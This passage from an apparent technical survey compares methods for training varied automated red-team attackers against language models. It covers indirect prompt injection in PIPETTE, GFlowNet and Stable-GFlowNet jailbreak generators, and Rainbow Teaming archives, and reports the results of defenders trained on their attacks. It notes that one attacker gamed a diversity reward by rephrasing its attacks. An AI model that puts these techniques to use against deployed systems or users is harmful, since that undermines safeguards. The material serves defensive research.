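| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Assigned goals, one attempt | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
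| Several attempts, novelty of style | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

Assigning goals produced much of the gain in variety. Attackers with several attempts added more variety but succeeded somewhat less often. They also mostly ignored their goals, and the goal-specific graders counted only 3 percent of their attacks as successful, compared with 15 percent for attackers trained on single attempts. A separate experiment on planting instructions in web pages and tool outputs used only the goal-specific grader to measure success. In that experiment, the style reward raised stylistic variety from 0.56 ± 0.15 to 0.62 ± 0.06, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

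*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used similar rewards for adversaries that disturb simulated robots or play against them. For example, one reward encouraged the adversary to reach states it had rarely visited. With novelty rewards, the adversary reduced performance by 34 to 54 percent in robots trained to be robust. But when success was rarely rewarded, seeking novelty could distract the adversary late in training, so Zheng and colleagues adjusted the weight of the novelty reward automatically.

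Their adjustment is meant to produce an adversary that is still optimal when judged by the attack reward alone. In the two-family example, only an adversary that always uses A meets this condition, since B works less often. Novelty then helps the adversary find a strong attack but doesn't keep weaker ones in use. Hong and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment, which would put the main reward first.

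### Paying for strategies not yet covered

Variety matters when developers use the attacks to train a defender. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in documents or web pages that an AI agent reads. They collected attacks with two existing GRPO-trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and trained defenders on each collection.

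PISmith's attacks succeeded on 69 percent of the training tasks against Qwen3-4B, an open model, and RL-Hammer's succeeded on 33 percent. But a defender trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks did worse than one trained on RL-Hammer's. The strongest of three unseen attacks succeeded on 47.5 percent of test tasks against the first defender and 27.5 percent against the second. He et al. suspect that PISmith's extra successes mostly repeated a few strategies. However, there were only 40 test tasks, and in the three other comparisons, results for the two sets of attacks differed by one or two tasks.

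The PISmith attacker uses an entropy bonus to keep its attacks varied, and RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding their attacker for differences in wording or embeddings. According to He and colleagues, those developers reported that the attacker earned the rewards by changing letter case, rephrasing, or adding irrelevant text at the start, without changing its underlying strategy.

PIPETTE instead measures whether known strategies can explain an attack:

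1. A small language model reads each successful attack and describes how its parts redirect the agent, leaving out details of the task.
2. An encoder turns these descriptions into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $X$. Dictionary learning then finds 32 shared vectors, the columns of $D$, that can reproduce them in sparse combinations. It minimizes $\tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_1$, where $\Gamma$ holds the weights and the last term pushes most of them to zero. A language model gives each shared vector a name and a description.
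3. For a new attack, the method finds the five dictionary entries that contribute most to reproducing its description. A larger language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, this rating is the Explainability Score, $\mathrm{ES}$.

The attacker earns a coverage reward of $1-\mathrm{ES}$ for a successful attack and nothing for a failed one. Rephrasing a known attack should leave $\mathrm{ES}$ near 1, so it should earn almost no coverage reward.

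The grading rule heavily rewards partial novelty. The grader splits an attack into components and gives critical ones double weight. If an attack has four critical components and the dictionary explains three, the rating is 2, which gives a score of 0.25 and a coverage reward of 0.75. An attacker could therefore earn most of the reward by adding one new component to a familiar attack, even if the familiar part alone made the attack succeed.

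PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. It keeps the old strategies and adds successful attacks that scored below 0.5. With a fixed dictionary, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it indefinitely. If PIPETTE discarded old strategies, the attacker could return to them and collect the reward again.

The coverage reward also provides a learning signal when every attack in a group succeeds. PIPETTE normalizes each reward separately, as AdvGRPO does, so the coverage reward can still favour the less familiar attacks.

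In the two-family example, suppose the dictionary contains A but not B, and we add the coverage reward with a weight of 0.5, without normalization. B's average reward is then $0.52\times1.5=0.78$ and A's is 0.62, so the attacker switches to B. After the next rebuild, the dictionary contains both families, and A has the higher average reward again. The collected attacks include both families, although the final attacker may use only one. That is enough for PIPETTE because the defender trains on the whole collection.

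Defenders trained on PIPETTE's attacks did best in all four comparisons. The table gives the success rate of the strongest unseen attack:

| Defender and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
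| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's collection protected the defender on three to six more of the 40 tasks than the better of the two other collections. It also explained unseen attacks better, with average Explainability Scores of about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20 and 0.35.

The coverage reward may not be the only cause of PIPETTE's results. PIPETTE's attacker trained on 12 tasks per step and the other two attackers on 4, so it encountered each of the 560 training tasks about 5.4 times, compared with 1.8 for the others. PIPETTE also collected more attacks. He et al. acknowledge that the attackers differed in sampling and in the size of their collections, and that they have not checked the grader's ratings against human judgments. A run with the coverage weight set to zero and everything else unchanged would isolate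 the effect of the reward.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Distribution matching trains the generator to produce each output with probability $R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs. The distance from this target is

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi\,\Big\|\,\frac{R}{Z}\Big)=\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log R(x)]-H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the generator's whole output. Minimizing the distance therefore means maximizing expected log-reward plus entropy. At the optimum, the two families get 54 and 46 percent. To reach the same mix from an even reference model, a KL penalty on the ordinary objective would need a weight of 0.57, more than 100 times the 0.005 that Tava used.

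Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are models for sampling in this way. They build an output step by step, as a language model builds a text. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the loss that language-model versions mostly use. Each text has only one order of construction, from left to right, so the loss takes a simple form:

$$L(x)=\big(\log Z_\theta+\log\pi_\theta(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2,$$

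where $Z_\theta$ is a learned estimate of $Z$. If the loss is zero for every text, then $\pi_\theta(x)=R(x)/Z_\theta$, and $Z_\theta$ must equal $Z$ because probabilities sum to 1. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) gives the more general result that, for any fixed rule for tracing outputs back to their start, only one forward policy minimizes the loss.

Earlier GFlowNet losses compared neighbouring steps, so the learning signal from a high reward moved back only one step at a time. Trajectory balance uses the reward to update every step at once, but according to the 2022 paper, its reliance on long sampled sequences can make the gradient noisier.

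On the generator's own samples, the method turns out to be a policy gradient. With $s(x)$ again the score, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the policy is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\log Z_\theta+\log\pi_\theta(x)-\log R(x))\,s(x)\big]=2\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta\,\Big\|\,\frac{R}{Z}\Big).$$

Training lowers this quantity, so it behaves like REINFORCE with the reward $\log R(x)-\log\pi_\theta(x)$. An output becomes less rewarding as it becomes more common, which keeps the generator varied. The estimate $\log Z_\theta$ serves only as a baseline, so an error in it just adds noise, and even a perfectly matched generator would keep receiving random updates. When training reuses stored samples, as Kwon and colleagues' method does, an error in $Z_\theta$ also biases the gradient.

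Noisy rewards cause another problem because the loss uses their logarithm. Suppose each attack gets one reply, and the algorithm records success as 1 and failure as 0.001, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. The generator then matches the average logarithm of the reward instead of the logarithm of the average reward. The odds of family A over the other family become $1000^{0.10}$, or about 2 to 1, so A's share rises from 54 to 67 percent. If failure were recorded as one millionth, A's share would be 80 percent. Averaging many replies before taking the logarithm would mostly remove this distortion.

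### What Stable-GFlowNet changed

Kwon and colleagues found that standard GFlowNet training on attack prompts was unstable and often produced a narrow range of prompts. They attribute this to errors in $Z_\theta$ and noise in the rewards, including the toxicity scores of about 0.2 to 0.3 that the classifier gives gibberish. Stable-GFlowNet addresses these problems in three ways.

The new loss compares two attacks, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and equals $(f(x_1)-f(x_2))^2$, where $f(x)=\log\pi_\theta(x)-\log R(x)$. The unknown normalizing constant $Z$ cancels in the difference. If both attacks are sampled independently from the generator, the expected loss is twice the variance of $f$. It is zero only if $f$ is constant, which means the generator samples attacks in proportion to their reward.

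**Ignoring small differences.** The method skips pairs whose log-rewards differ by less than 0.5, because noise could easily explain such a gap. Kwon and colleagues proved that the optimum stays the same if the remaining pairs link all outputs directly or indirectly. In the two-family example, the log-rewards differ by 0.18, so the method never compares A with B directly. It can learn their ratio only through comparisons with other attacks whose rewards are below 0.32. A batch containing only A and B, with exact rewards, would provide no gradient.

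**Filtering gibberish.** An attack earns no reward if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable, on average, under a reference model. Without a filter like this, training with either the old loss or the new one ended with no successful attacks. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to training getting stuck, but the target distribution would also contain too much gibberish. Suppose gibberish texts earn 0.2, good attacks earn 0.9, and there are 1,000 times as many gibberish texts. Good attacks would then make up less than half a percent of the output even if training worked perfectly.

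Kwon and colleagues compared standard GFlowNet training with Stable-GFlowNet, using an attacker and a target model with 1.5 billion parameters each. They sampled 1,024 attacks from each method and counted each cluster of successful attacks as one unique attack. Standard training produced about 18 unique attacks with a success rate of 94 percent, while Stable-GFlowNet produced 134 ± 13 with a success rate of 93 percent.

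Much of this gain came from the filter. Multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability, a common way to discourage gibberish, gave 14 unique attacks with the standard loss, and the new filter gave 67. With the filter in place, Kwon and colleagues compared several replacements for the learned $Z_\theta$:

| Training loss | Unique attacks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned $Z_\theta$ | 67 | 85.8% |
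| Batch mean of $f$ | 106 | 91.4% |
| Batch median of $f$ | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pairs | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairs, ignoring small differences | 121 | 92.2% |

Any replacement for $Z_\theta$ helped. The same sensitivity appeared in molecule generation, where the standard loss failed to converge from an initial $Z$ of 0 but converged from 10.

The evidence for ignoring small differences is weaker. If we average the pair loss over every pair in a batch, it equals exactly twice the batch-mean loss:

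$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(f_i-f_j)^2=\frac{2}{N}\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The plain pairwise loss and the batch-mean loss have the same gradient apart from a factor of two, which makes little difference to most optimizers. The 8.5-point gap between their success rates is therefore probably due to chance. Ignoring small differences raised success by 9.3 points over the plain pairwise loss but by only 0.8 points over the batch-mean loss.

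The variety was useful for training defenders. A defender fine-tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks complied with only 0.03 percent of the standard GFlowNet's attacks, while one fine-tuned on the standard GFlowNet's attacks complied with 22.5 percent of Stable-GFlowNet's. Stable-GFlowNet's lead was smaller on models that the attacker had not trained on. On Gemma 3, it found 35 ± 10 unique attacks, while the best alternative found 31 ± 5.

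### Keeping an archive of attacks

An archive preserves variety without relying on the generator's probabilities. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) adapts a search method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found so far in each cell of a grid. For attack prompts, one axis of the grid might list kinds of harm and the other styles of attack. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes the basic MAP-Elites algorithm, which picks a stored solution at random, changes it slightly, finds the result's cell, and stores the result if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there.

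*Rainbow Teaming* replaces the random change with a language model that rewrites a stored attack to fit a chosen cell. Another model compares the new attack with the one already in that cell. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that also describes the method, explains that this works because an attack that succeeds for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to succeed for another. To apply the method elsewhere, researchers have to supply the categories, the rewriting step and the comparison.

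As with stored mazes, there is no trained generator that could lose its variety. A stronger attack can replace only the attack in its own cell. In the two-family example, an archive with one cell per family keeps one attack from A and one from B, whatever their success rates.

If two strategies fall in the same cell, though, the archive keeps only one of them. Finer categories help, but a grid with three features of ten values each has 1,000 cells to fill. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, *Rainbow Teaming* found 33 unique attacks with a success rate of 66 percent, more than the standard GFlowNet but far fewer than Stable-GFlowNet. A defender fine-tuned on Rainbow Teaming's attacks still complied with 83 percent of Stable-GFlowNet's. Kwon and colleagues explain that Rainbow Teaming's attacks cannot go beyond the predefined grid. The method also depends on how well a frozen language model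 follows instructions to write attacks.

Noise can fill an archive with weak attacks that succeeded by luck. Suppose the basic algorithm tries 20 attacks in a cell, each with a true success rate of 5 percent, and tests each once. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds and enters the archive with a perfect score, which no later attack can beat. Retesting stored attacks would expose most of the weak ones, but it requires more replies from the opponent.

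Archive search also takes many attempts when every task needs its own search. One of He and colleagues' test attacks evolves a grid of candidates, using up to 248 attempts per task. Running it to that limit on all 560 training tasks would take about 139,000 attempts, compared with 18,000 for training PIPETTE's attacker. They therefore used search to test finished defenders and reinforcement learning to collect training attacks.

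### What variety costs in success

With only A and B, no mix can lower the success rate by more than 10 points. Real attackers also have many strategies that rarely work. The last column of the table gives the results with 20 more families that each succeed 5 percent of the time. All families have the same number of wordings and the same probability under the reference model, and the novelty reward depends on an attack's family rather than its wording.

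| Objective | A's share with two families | Success with two families | Success with 20 weak families added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 100% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.005 | nearly 100% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.1 | 73% | 59.3% | 56.8% |
| Novelty reward, weight 0.5 | 60% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Proportional to reward | 54% | 57.4% | 32.9% |
| Archive, one cell per family | 50% | 57.0% | 9.7% |

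The objectives that give the most even mixes of A and B lose the most when weak families are available. An archive can recover by dropping low-scoring cells. A novelty reward avoids the loss in this example because the bonus for a new family is too small to make up for the family's weakness. The reward would lose that advantage if it measured only wording, because the generator could then collect the whole bonus by rephrasing A, without ever producing B.

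Sampling in proportion to a power of the reward is a compromise. With the fifth power, A gets 71 percent and B 29 percent, and the success rate is 59.1 percent whether or not the weak families are included. The exponent needs tuning like any other weight, and a high one brings back the original problem, since at the hundredth power A outnumbers B by more than 40 million to one.
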